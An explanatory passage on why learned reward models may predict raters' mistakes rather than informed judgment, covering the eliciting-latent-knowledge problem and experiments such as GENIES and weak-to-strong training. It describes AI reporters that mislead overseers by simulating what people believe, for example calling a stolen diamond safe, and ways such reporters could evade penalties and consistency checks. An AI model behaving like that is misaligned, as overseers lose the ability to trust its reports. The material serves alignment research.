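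The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable learner will end up modeling the person who supplies the labels. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, he imagines teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person puts objects on the pedestal, and another, called User2, presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. Each press is the last step in a chain of causes: a strawberry is on the pedestal, User2 sees it, decides that it is a strawberry, and presses the button.

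The developers want the AI to learn the concept at the start of this chain, but concepts nearer the end fit the labels better. If User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, a theory of what makes the button go down can explain the label, which no theory of strawberries can do. If convincing fakes get into the training data, the best theory must also include what makes User2 believe something is a strawberry. This theory still fits ordinary cases, because User2 presses the button for real strawberries too. Making a plastic strawberry and waiting for User2's verdict wouldn't show the AI which concept the developers intended, because User2 would press the button.

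In *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky applies the argument to human feedback in general. He calls raters' mistakes "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of human answers will predict these errors too, and will give higher scores to whatever causes people to make them.

Because the errors are compact, a predictor can learn them from a modest number of ratings. A crude rule like "give 0.9 to intricate patches with polished write-ups" takes few bits to describe and requires no understanding of the rater's mind, so even a fairly weak model could learn it. Yudkowsky expects a predictor to learn raters' errors only once it is intelligent enough to understand User2's psychology, perhaps long after it has learned about strawberries. That seems right for subtle errors.

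The argument concerns the best possible fit, and a real model may fall well short of it. Yudkowsky himself thought the problem might be solvable. One solution he suggested is to stop the learned concept of a strawberry from drawing on the AI's model of User2. But he worried that the AI might instead learn very complicated properties of the strawberry that effectively describe how User2 reacts to it.

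### Tolerating or removing the mistakes

Christiano and colleagues agree that systematic errors favor the human simulator, and they cite Yudkowsky's page. But they consider bad data the lesser problem, because both predictors would fit even perfect data equally well and because they see several promising ways to deal with mistakes.

The developers would start with a more forgiving loss. For each answer, they generate an alternative and penalize the original only if a person is confident that it is clearly worse. Copying arbitrary details of how people answer then doesn't lower the human simulator's loss. This would also help when raters are guessing about intricate patches, since they would rarely be confident enough to penalize anything. But raters who trust the write-up of an unsound patch would still confidently penalize a low score for that patch.

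Other forgiving losses assume that a certain share of the labels are wrong and try to subtract the effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for comparisons in which each label has the same probability ε of being flipped, and suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real data. In the patch example, 10,000 of the 100,000 ratings are wrong, so ε is 0.1. If we apply the same correction to approvals, the output that fits best for a group of patches is

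(approval rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For intricate patches this is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1, so the corrected predictor assigns every intricate patch a probability of 1 of being sound. The correction uses the right overall error rate but assumes the errors are spread evenly, when they are all on intricate patches.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a method in which the chance of a flipped label depends on the content, which is more realistic. But the method is based on the premise that the rater's underlying judgment is sound and that noise usually comes from outside causes, such as distraction or label tampering, whereas a misleading write-up affects the judgment itself.

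Christiano and colleagues also propose training an AI critic to point out how a person might be wrong. A critic might tell the reviewer of the database patch that the write-up omits who can read the temporary store, and the reviewer might then decline to rate it. Christiano and colleagues accept frequent abstentions as long as enough confident judgments remain. They expect the task to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will think. They concede that a sophisticated AI may be able to make a person doubt anything, so developers would need some way to keep the critic honest. Even a good critic mostly turns mistaken approvals into abstentions, which restores the tie between the two predictors but gives the informed one no advantage.

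Another suggestion is to find the harmful labels and discard them or check them more carefully. If a few labels tip training toward the human simulator, those labels should have a large effect on the answers in cases where the two reporters disagree. Influence functions, a statistical technique, can estimate this effect without retraining the model.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested the technique on reward models. They flipped 6.56% of 15,000 training labels to favor longer answers, then looked for labels that hurt the model's performance on a separate set of comparisons where the better answer was concise. Given one flipped label and one unflipped label, the method ranked the flipped one as more harmful about 80% of the time, or 71% when the labels were flipped to favor flattery. Other methods that scored each label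 were right about 60% of the time. When the researchers applied the method to the original human labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

The method worked with as few as 50 trusted comparisons, but those had to target the suspected bias. With comparisons from a different dataset, the success rate was only 62%. For intricate patches, the trusted set would have to consist of separating labels, which follow informed approval in cases where naive approval differs. Developers who rely on the same raters have no such labels. The mistakes also would not look like outliers, because raters approve 9,000 of the 10,000 unsound intricate patches.

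The last reply is that some mistakes may not matter. If a learning method would favor the honest reporter given perfect data, it should still do so with slightly imperfect data. Christiano and colleagues call this the "margin of error", and in the break-even rule it is the head start *H*. They would also like errors to be so rare that the training data probably contain none. A learner that needs 10,000 examples would then need an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, and one that needs a billion examples would need a rate of around one in a billion. They think enough care might achieve even this. That seems plausible for questions like whether a diamond is in plain view, especially if people skip every doubtful case, but not for ordinary ratings, since experienced lawyers often preferred a weaker document when it was longer.

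### Many other predictors that fit

A predictor that outputs considered approval, the reviewer's rating after long thought, also fits the ratings of simple patches. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar reporter. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the outcome truthfully. These labels penalize a reporter that simulates the watchers, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. If people could think of 100 software flaws in the camera, this reporter checks for all 100, so it catches every trick the operator tries. It would still miss an attack that exploits physics no human knows.

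*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the human simulator as one example of a broad class of reporters that work out answers instead of reading them from the prediction model. Some of these might reason very differently from people. They would do well on questions that people can answer but would probably generalize only slightly beyond them, because they lack the ability to go further and not because they are trying to please people.

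Adding ratings of intricate patches rules out many predictors, but others besides the naive one still fit. A predictor that gave 0.91 to sound intricate patches and 0.89 to unsound ones would fit 1,000 ratings less than one bit worse than the naive predictor. It would rank every sound patch above every unsound one, so an agent that chose the highest-scoring patches would choose well. Another predictor could reverse the two numbers and fit the ratings equally well. A developer can tell almost nothing from the ratings about which of these predictors they will get.

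Real reward models also disagree after learning from the same ratings. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on ten reward models trained in the same way on the same data. Their scores for the same answer varied widely. The gaps between their scores for preferred and rejected answers also varied widely, so the models differed by more than an added constant, which the Bradley-Terry formula would ignore.

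Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the sample of text it learns from, and fine-tuned each copy five times. The resulting models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like the training data. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

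Some of those disagreements may have been over summaries of nearly equal quality. But the outputs that one model scored highest also got significantly lower scores from models from other pretraining runs. Models from the same pretraining run agreed with it more closely, even though all 25 were trained on the same ratings.

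## What the pretrained model adds to the ratings

When two predictors fit the ratings equally well, the learning method's inductive bias determines which one developers get. In a reward model, much of that bias comes from pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of ratings. The pretraining text includes code reviews, bug reports and a lot of advertising, and what the model learned from it affects how it scores patches unlike any the raters saw.

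### How ratings spread to new actions

Razin, Lin and colleagues worked out how this happens in a simplified case in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). A language model turns the description of an action into a long list of numbers, called its hidden representation *h*. The usual reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Suppose that training changes only the weights. One small training step on a chosen action *a*⁺ and a rejected action *a*⁻ then changes the score of any other action *b* by

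Δr(*b*) = η × *g* × *h*(*b*) · (*h*(*a*⁺) − *h*(*a*⁻))

Here η is the step size, *g* is the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The score of *b* rises if its representation is closer to that of the chosen action than to that of the rejected one. The pretrained model's representations therefore determine which other actions the raters' choice raises.

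Suppose a patch is represented by only two numbers, one for soundness and one for the polish of its write-up. Sound simple patches have (1, 0.5) and unsound ones (−1, −0.5), because careful programmers tend to write better descriptions. The difference is (2, 1). If the pretrained model represents faults in intricate patches clearly, an unsound intricate patch with a polished write-up might have (−1, 1). Its dot product with the difference is −2 + 1 = −1, so its score falls. If the model represents the fault only weakly, the patch might have (−0.2, 1). The dot product is then −0.4 + 1 = 0.6, so its score rises even though the ratings are the same.

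Fine-tuning usually changes the representations as well as the weights. Razin and colleagues trained whole networks in their experiments, and the results still matched the predictions from the simplified case.

### Whether honest judgment is the simpler function

Many machine-learning researchers expect pretraining to help. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes seven years of conversations with them and says that a large fraction of the optimists expect to find a way to make sufficiently capable models report their beliefs honestly.

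He imagines an AI that makes money for its user and also answers questions. If it buys a stock because it has inferred from executives' talks that a merger is coming, it should tell the user about the merger. Developers would train it only on questions that people can answer reliably. The hope is that the AI easily learns to answer honestly, because it already has a belief about the merger and there may be a simple way to put that belief into words. Similarly, a language model that can already tell working code from broken code would only have to connect that ability to its score.

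But an AI may just as naturally learn to predict what a person would say. If its main task already requires predicting people, it can reuse that machinery to answer questions, whereas it may need new machinery to put its own beliefs into words. Language models seem especially prone to this problem because they learned by predicting text that people wrote.

Christiano tried to remove this advantage in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*. His idea was to offset the complexity of honest answering by using it to narrow down the possible models of people. Suppose the honest translation takes 1,000 bits to describe. If requiring a model of people to agree with that translation on the training questions rules out all but one in 2^1000 candidates, the right model takes 1,000 fewer bits to pick out, so the honest translation adds nothing to the total. Christiano soon concluded that his algorithm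 probably didn't work. He was still fairly optimistic that some approach could deal with the reuse of machinery and with predictable errors in the labels, but he expected many further reasons for failure.

### Penalties that favor the honest reporter

In the report about the vault, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty to add to the training loss that would be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator. In the break-even rule, such a penalty would increase the informed predictor's head start *H*.

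They tested each idea on a simple case in which the AI and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities.

The simulator has to contain the person's whole network, while the translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the AI's network. But these rules could be very long if the AI's network is very large. Suppose the AI models a room in terms of fundamental physics, and someone asks how many people are in it. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and eventually to people. Each extra layer makes the translator more complex while the simulator stays the same size, so with enough layers, a complexity penalty favors the simulator.

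For an approval predictor, this penalty could fail much sooner, because a short rule about polished write-ups may be enough to fit the ratings.

A penalty on computation time might favor the translator over the simulator. The AI has already worked out where the diamond is in order to predict the video, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator has to do the person's reasoning from the beginning. But if the AI's network has 10^13 variables, even looking up the answer could take a lot of computation, and the person's reasoning might take little in the training cases. Harder training cases would help only if the translator could solve them with less computation than the simulator, and some, such as an encrypted message, might be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues found this penalty more hopeful than the one on complexity, because they couldn't rule out a set of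 training cases that gives the translator a lasting advantage.

Penalizing reporters that rely on the AI's late steps can fail to rule out the simulator. The penalty targets the simulator's need for the predicted video, which the AI computes last. But suppose a skilled thief rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. The AI may then predict what people will believe before it predicts whether the theft happens. A reporter that bases its answer on the earlier prediction avoids the penalty and says the diamond is safe.

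A translator fits the internal details of one AI, while a simulator works with any AI that produces a video, so developers could discourage simulators by penalizing reporters that work with many AIs. A simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which AI it is connected to and giving nonsense answers for every AI except the intended one. This check adds little complexity if the intended AI has a short description.

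Developers could check for inconsistency by comparing answers across many scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical but tampering is obvious in only one, a simulator will report tampering only there, which looks suspicious. To pass, a dishonest reporter would have to give consistent answers across a huge number of possible scenes, and honest reporting might take less computation. However, its answers only have to look consistent to the people checking them. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this is always possible and could sometimes take less computation than translation, but they said their argument for this was far from conclusive.

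Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. If two worlds look the same on camera but the diamond is missing from one, only the translator's answers differ. In the patch example, this reward would favor the informed predictor over one that gives every intricate patch 0.9. But it would equally favor a predictor that scores unsound patches high and sound ones low.

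Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works no matter how the AI thinks, so they rejected any penalty that had even one plausible way to fail. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a method meeting this standard exists. A penalty that fails the standard might still work on real networks, and an ordinary reward model might learn honest judgment without any penalty.

### What GENIES found in 2023

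Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested what reward models learn from ratings that people can give reliably. They trained language models, mostly Meta's LLaMA-30B, to pick the response that better followed an instruction, using about 650 examples of one kind of task, and then tested them on another kind. They did this for 69 pairs of tasks, which they called distribution shifts.

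Some of the shifts between training and test tasks were large. After training on programming tasks, the model was 84% accurate on questions about US history, where guessing would give 50%. After training on easy pattern puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones. These scores alone don't show that the model had learned a general concept of following instructions.

Other shifts tested for specific mistakes. For example, one set of instructions offered the responder $100 or a free personal trainer for disobeying. The table shows some of the results. The fourth column gives the accuracy of the original language model, with no training on ratings, when it picks the response to which it assigns a higher probability.

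| Training task | What the better response does in the test | Accuracy | Accuracy of picking the more probable text | Best accuracy after training on the test task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US history | Is unhelpful, as the instruction asks | 12% | 14% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Avoids a common human reasoning error | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Programming | Is wrong, as the instruction asks | 42% | 18% | 95% |
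| Mathematics | Obeys despite a reward for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Programming | Avoids a popular misconception | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| Pattern puzzles | Avoids repeating the user's mistake | 94% | 52% | 97% |

The last column helps to separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it. Clymer and colleagues define elicitation as

elicitation = *S* / *T*

where *S* is the accuracy after training on the original task and *T* is the best accuracy after training on the test task. For popular misconceptions this is 59/94, or about 63%. They also subtract the accuracy *Z* of picking the more probable text, which gives (*S* − *Z*)/*T*, or about 19% for the same test. This measures how much the training on ratings added. The measures are imperfect because training on the test task can teach a model new skills, in which case *T* overstates what it could do before.

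People can easily judge most of these tests because they can see that an instruction asks for a wrong answer and that one of the responses gives it. Naive and informed approval therefore agree, and the reward model's output differs from both.

### A preference for probable text

The reward models tended to fail where the original language model had assigned a higher probability (lower perplexity) to the worse response. Across the 69 shifts, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the accuracy of picking the more probable text. They were right in 66% of the test cases and chose the more probable text in 70%.

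This is surprising because Clymer and colleagues replaced the language model's final layer with a random one, which did not initially favor probable text over improbable text. They considered several explanations.

*T* was close to 100% on most of those tests and had almost no correlation with the reward model's accuracy, which suggests that the model had the ability to do better.

The model might also have learned the shortcut of favoring the more probable response, since that was usually the better one during training. If so, the shortcut should have been stronger in models whose training data followed this pattern more closely, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.2. Models trained on data where the more probable response was usually the worse one showed no clear preference in either direction.

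They favored the explanation that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable personality, are more prominent in the model and easier for fine-tuning to pick up, but they had only weak evidence for this.

Larger models did better on the shifts that were merely large, but on average they did no better on the tests for specific mistakes. The larger models' mistakes also overlapped more with those of the probable-text rule. The models ranged only from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

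Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark and tried several other training methods. The best, Mass Mean Shift, averages the model's internal activity for good responses, subtracts the average for bad ones, and prefers new responses whose activity points in the resulting direction. Its elicitation was 12 percentage points higher than that of picking the more probable text, compared with 4 points for ordinary fine-tuning and a ceiling of about 48. It was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on new examples of the task a model had trained on, with 94% accuracy against 86%, so a developer who tested only on familiar tasks would have chosen the method that generalized less well.

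### Wording and the design of the model

Later studies also found that reward models generalize poorly to some unfamiliar text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which replacing some words in responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%. Some of this drop is expected, since damaged text is harder for anyone to judge.

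Razin and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing the wording and keeping the meaning. They compared the usual design with an implicit reward model, which has no separate scoring layer. Its score depends on how much more probable an answer has become since fine-tuning began:

r(*y*) = β × ln(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*))

Here π(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* under the fine-tuned language model, π_ref(*y*) is its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. Both designs can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss.

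In one experiment, the researchers asked whether a model agreed with various statements. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained both designs to prefer agreement. Both were 100% accurate on the original answers. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the usual design stayed at 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%, preferring disagreement almost every time.

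Making one word more probable makes other words less probable, including those with similar meanings. Training an implicit model to favor one way of agreeing can therefore lower its score for another.

The difference was smaller in more realistic tests with six language models. The usual design generally did better than implicit models when the researchers paraphrased answers or translated them into French or Spanish, although it also lost some accuracy on the reworded answers. Implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. So a design that is sensitive to wording isn't always worse in unfamiliar situations.

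*GRAM* (2025) compares the usual reward models, which map an answer to a number, with generative ones, which express their judgment as text. The usual models were more accurate on new examples from the training dataset, but the generative ones were more accurate on a different benchmark, a reversal also seen in GENIES. The paper suggests that a capable language model overfits more easily when it only has to produce a number.

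### Values from the base model

A reward model can also inherit value biases from its base model, the language model it starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score a large set of one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

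Models based on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", relatively high, while models based on Gemma did so for words about communion (relationships with others), such as "love" and "friends". The effect sizes were medium. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma models included five about communion and none about agency, compared with 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency for the Llama models.

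The researchers found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma models gave to these words even before any instruction training. In all 21 pairs of models they compared, Llama gave "Freedom" a higher probability relative to "Love" than Gemma did.

They then trained their own reward models on identical ratings, starting from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in values was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, roughly 100,000 comparisons or more were needed to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma. That many comparisons did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

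The two reward models learned from the same ratings, so differences between raters can't explain why the models disagree. At least one model must rank some words differently than the raters would. The study doesn't show which model does, because there is no correct answer to what the greatest thing ever is. One-word answers are also far simpler than the actions an agent might propose.

Christian and colleagues also examined two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The two models still differed strikingly in their values. The method used to train them deliberately preserved the base model's ability to produce text, which may be why more of its values survived. If so, keeping more of the pretrained model could help a predictor generalize but also preserve values that the raters never expressed.

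Some human-like tendencies in a reward model may have sources besides pretraining. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that scores respond more to differences among positive words when the question asks for the best thing, and more to differences among negative words when it asks for the worst. People show a similar framing effect. The paper suggests that asking raters only which answer is better, never which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful answers.

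### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can choose the same answer as raters without detecting what made that answer better. Generative reward models often write a rationale before giving a verdict, so researchers can compare it with the reasons people gave.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred the second of two answers, partly because the first broke the limit and left out the game's name. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second answer. The stronger model, o3, identified both faults in the first. The smaller model, o3-mini, praised the second for its emoji and for a heading that said the ads were under 100 characters, but did not check whether they were.

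Of the 19 models tested, even the best gave only about 40% of the human experts' reasons. Some models with similarly accurate verdicts differed greatly in their reasons.

Training a model on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. One model gave 25% of the human experts' reasons before this training and 21% after, and the share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the researchers also rewarded the model for giving the experts' reasons, it gave 37% of them and judged answers more accurately on two other benchmarks.

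*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in several models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a small model trained specifically as a judge for 44%. These models are from 2025, so the figures may be lower for current ones. On mathematical problems, models rarely reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

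The researchers attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A guess at the result of a long calculation will almost certainly be wrong, but a guess at which of two responses is better will be right half the time. Training then rewards the lucky guess and whatever reasoning came with it. An approval predictor that only learns whether raters approved or rejected each patch has the same weakness.

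Both studies use human raters' reasons as the standard, so a model whose reasons meet it could still be a naive predictor. Reviewers might say they approved an intricate patch because the write-up was clear and the speed tests looked good. Rewarding a model for giving the same reasons would teach it to judge the patch as they did. The model's written reasons may also be a justification for a verdict it would have given anyway.

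### Approval from a familiar character

These experiments suggest that a predictor's output may match neither the actual rater's judgment nor an informed rater's. Clymer and colleagues think their reward models had learned to recognize the kind of personality common in internet text. Many people in that text are helpful, and many would take $100 to disobey. This would explain why the models rated helpful answers higher even when people had asked for unhelpful ones, and why they often approved of taking the money.

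It is hard to say how a predictor that imitates reviewers from its pretraining data would rate an intricate patch. Some reviewers on the internet approve anything with a tidy description, while others find the one line that leaks customer data. The predictor might imitate either kind depending on how the patch looks, and the choice of base model could matter as much as the choice of raters.

Ratings can override these tendencies, but the number needed varies widely. Clymer and colleagues found that replacing just 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test task was often enough to change how a model generalized. For instance, it greatly improved a model that had been repeating users' mistakes. But a model that had learned to prefer short answers still did so in a test where longer answers were better, even when 10% of its training examples came from that test.

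In contrast, the values that Christian and colleagues studied partly survived tens of thousands of comparisons. One likely reason is that few of those comparisons had much to do with freedom or love, whereas the six examples directly addressed the model's mistake. For an action they could not judge, raters would have to supply such examples without knowing which answer is right.

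## Experiments with strong models trained on weak, easy or wrong labels

Researchers can't directly test what a predictor learns about actions that no one can judge, because there are no correct labels to compare its outputs with. They instead use weak-to-strong training, in which a small AI model acts as the rater on tasks with known answers. A larger model learns from the small model's labels, some of which are wrong, and the researchers check how many of those mistakes the larger model repeats.

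### A small model in place of the rater

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this setup at OpenAI. They used language models from the GPT-4 family that differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. Each experiment compares three models:

- The **weak supervisor** is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labels new examples, some of them wrongly.
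- The **strong student** is a larger model that learns only from the supervisor's labels.
- The **strong ceiling** is the same larger model fine-tuned on correct labels, which gives an idea of what the student could achieve.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. In one experiment on classifying photographs, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate and the student 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for a student trained on correct labels. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, so the PGR was about 0.42.

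The main experiments covered 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
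| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Fine-tuning the student on the text of the answers first |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, even though ordinary fine-tuning trains them to copy the supervisor. But the gain was smallest in reward modeling, where the student is an approval predictor.

Burns and colleagues list the reason for this among their open questions. The PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points when they trained the student to predict the text of the chat answers, including the bad ones, before giving it any preference labels. Part of the problem may therefore be that the quality of a chat answer was not prominent in the student's representations. Another possible reason is that, unlike the correct answer to a science question, the answer a group of contractors preferred depends on their tastes and instructions,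 which a student can't work out from general knowledge.

### When students copy their supervisor's mistakes

If a supervisor is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a student that agrees with it only when it is right will agree at most 70% of the time. Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so those students must have copied some of the mistakes.

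When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best moment raised the PGR in reward modeling by about 5 percentage points. Finding that moment required correct labels, so this method could measure the problem but not fix it in practice.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging if it also holds for human mistakes, but Burns and colleagues suspect the cause is that large models have difficulty imitating small ones.

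To test this, the researchers made the supervisor's mistakes easier to imitate. In an experiment with science questions, they gave the supervisor only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels perfectly. The student then improved very little on the supervisor. When the researchers replaced these labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student was much more accurate than the labels.

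They also added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's answer, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A polished write-up has a similar effect in the patch example, because the predictor can infer from it what the rater will probably say.

In another test, only the longest questions had wrong labels. Students learned these errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes. Surface cues like length also sway human raters, as the lawyers' comparisons showed.

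### Rewarding the student's confidence

The remedy that worked best on the language benchmarks was an extra term in the loss. In effect, it replaces each label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Burns and colleagues raised α gradually during training, to 0.75 for the largest students. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

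Suppose we use this method for an intricate patch that raters approve 90% of the time. If the student already leans toward predicting that the patch is unsound, its average target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so training mostly preserves that prediction. If it leans toward predicting that the patch is sound, the target is 0.975. The method therefore helps a student that can already tell sound patches from unsound ones, but it also makes a student that leans toward approving anything with a polished write-up more confident in those approvals.

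The method's average PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 when the researchers stated the supervisor's answer in each question. It also requires an estimate of the fraction of examples that are positive, to set the threshold for rounding. Burns and colleagues could use one half because they had balanced their datasets.

### Training only on easy cases

Developers could also train only on ratings of simple patches, which raters judge correctly. Whether this works depends on how well models generalize from simple patches to intricate ones.

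Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that language models trained on easy questions often do well on hard ones, sometimes as well as models trained on hard questions. They used seven measures of difficulty, six of them defined in human terms, such as school grade level. They also point out that labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes, so easy data can be the better choice even for a developer who cares only about hard questions.

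*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applied the idea to reward models. The researchers trained them with human supervision on the three easiest of five levels of competition mathematics, then used them to score solutions to harder problems. A language model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning against such a reward model, solved 34.0% of a standard set of 500 problems. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% when a reward model picked the best of 1,024 attempts. Both figures include easy problems as well as hard ones.

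Burns and colleagues got a less favorable result in chess. They trained models on puzzles with Elo ratings below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as before the training, or slightly worse.

These experiments are good evidence that abilities carry over from easy cases to moderately harder ones. They are weaker evidence about whether a predictor outputs informed approval, because a model that fails a hard chess puzzle usually lacks the skill, and most of the tests had no misled rater for the model to imitate. GENIES did test for specific human mistakes, and its reward models did much worse on some of those tests than on ordinary changes of subject or difficulty.

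Developers would also have to know which ratings to leave out. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when around 60% of the labels were correct, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Ratings of intricate patches are only 50% accurate, so filtering looks worthwhile. But raters who trust the write-ups may be as confident about intricate patches as about simple ones, and a filter based on confidence would then keep both.

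### Reward models on unfamiliar datasets

Burns and colleagues mostly tested students on new examples of their training task. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, also tested reward models on datasets collected by other people. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small Llama or Qwen model on the original preference labels, had it label new comparisons, and trained a model with about 8 billion parameters on those labels.

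They report three measures, all in percentage points of accuracy:

- **Weak-to-strong raw gain** is the student's lead over its weak teacher on the dataset they trained on.
- **Absolute out-of-distribution gain** is the student's lead over the teacher on a different dataset.
- **Net transfer score** is the absolute gain minus any amount by which the student falls behind the teacher on the original dataset.

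For example, one student did 9.95 points better than its teacher on a new dataset but 15.67 points worse on the original one. Its net transfer score was 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72.

The table gives some of the students' leads over their teachers. The last column is for a method called representation anchoring.

| Student and training dataset | Test dataset | Ordinary training | With anchoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
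| Llama, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 2.32 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 0.60 | 4.41 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 3.57 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 1.46 | 8.19 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Harmless | Anthropic Harmless | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 0.52 | 1.65 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | −3.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | −0.04 | −2.61 |

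The ordinary students beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on new datasets. Their average lead there was about 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 on the datasets they had trained on. Le and colleagues describe these students as fragile on new datasets, which is true by comparison with the ceiling.

The students did fall much further short of the ceiling on new datasets, by an average of 6.37 points instead of 1.01. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those 6.37 points to the weak labels. The other 5.22 remained when the strong model trained on the original labels. In this study, switching to a new kind of comparison accounted for far more of the shortfall than the teacher's mistakes. Some of the shortfall may not be a failure of generalization. The datasets differ in their annotators and instructions as well as their questions, and people who give different instructions may rightly prefer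 different answers.

Representation anchoring keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model. During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same answers, and the loss becomes

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared difference between the two models' representations

Anchoring is meant to keep fine-tuning on one dataset from distorting general features that would be useful elsewhere, which fine-tuning can do. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. Lighter anchoring worked better, and the smallest λ tested, 0.0001, gave the best results. But anchoring made one of the transfers in the table worse, and no setting tested fixed this.

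Anchoring would help with intricate patches if the pretrained model clearly represents faults in code, but it could also preserve inherited values like those Christian and colleagues found.

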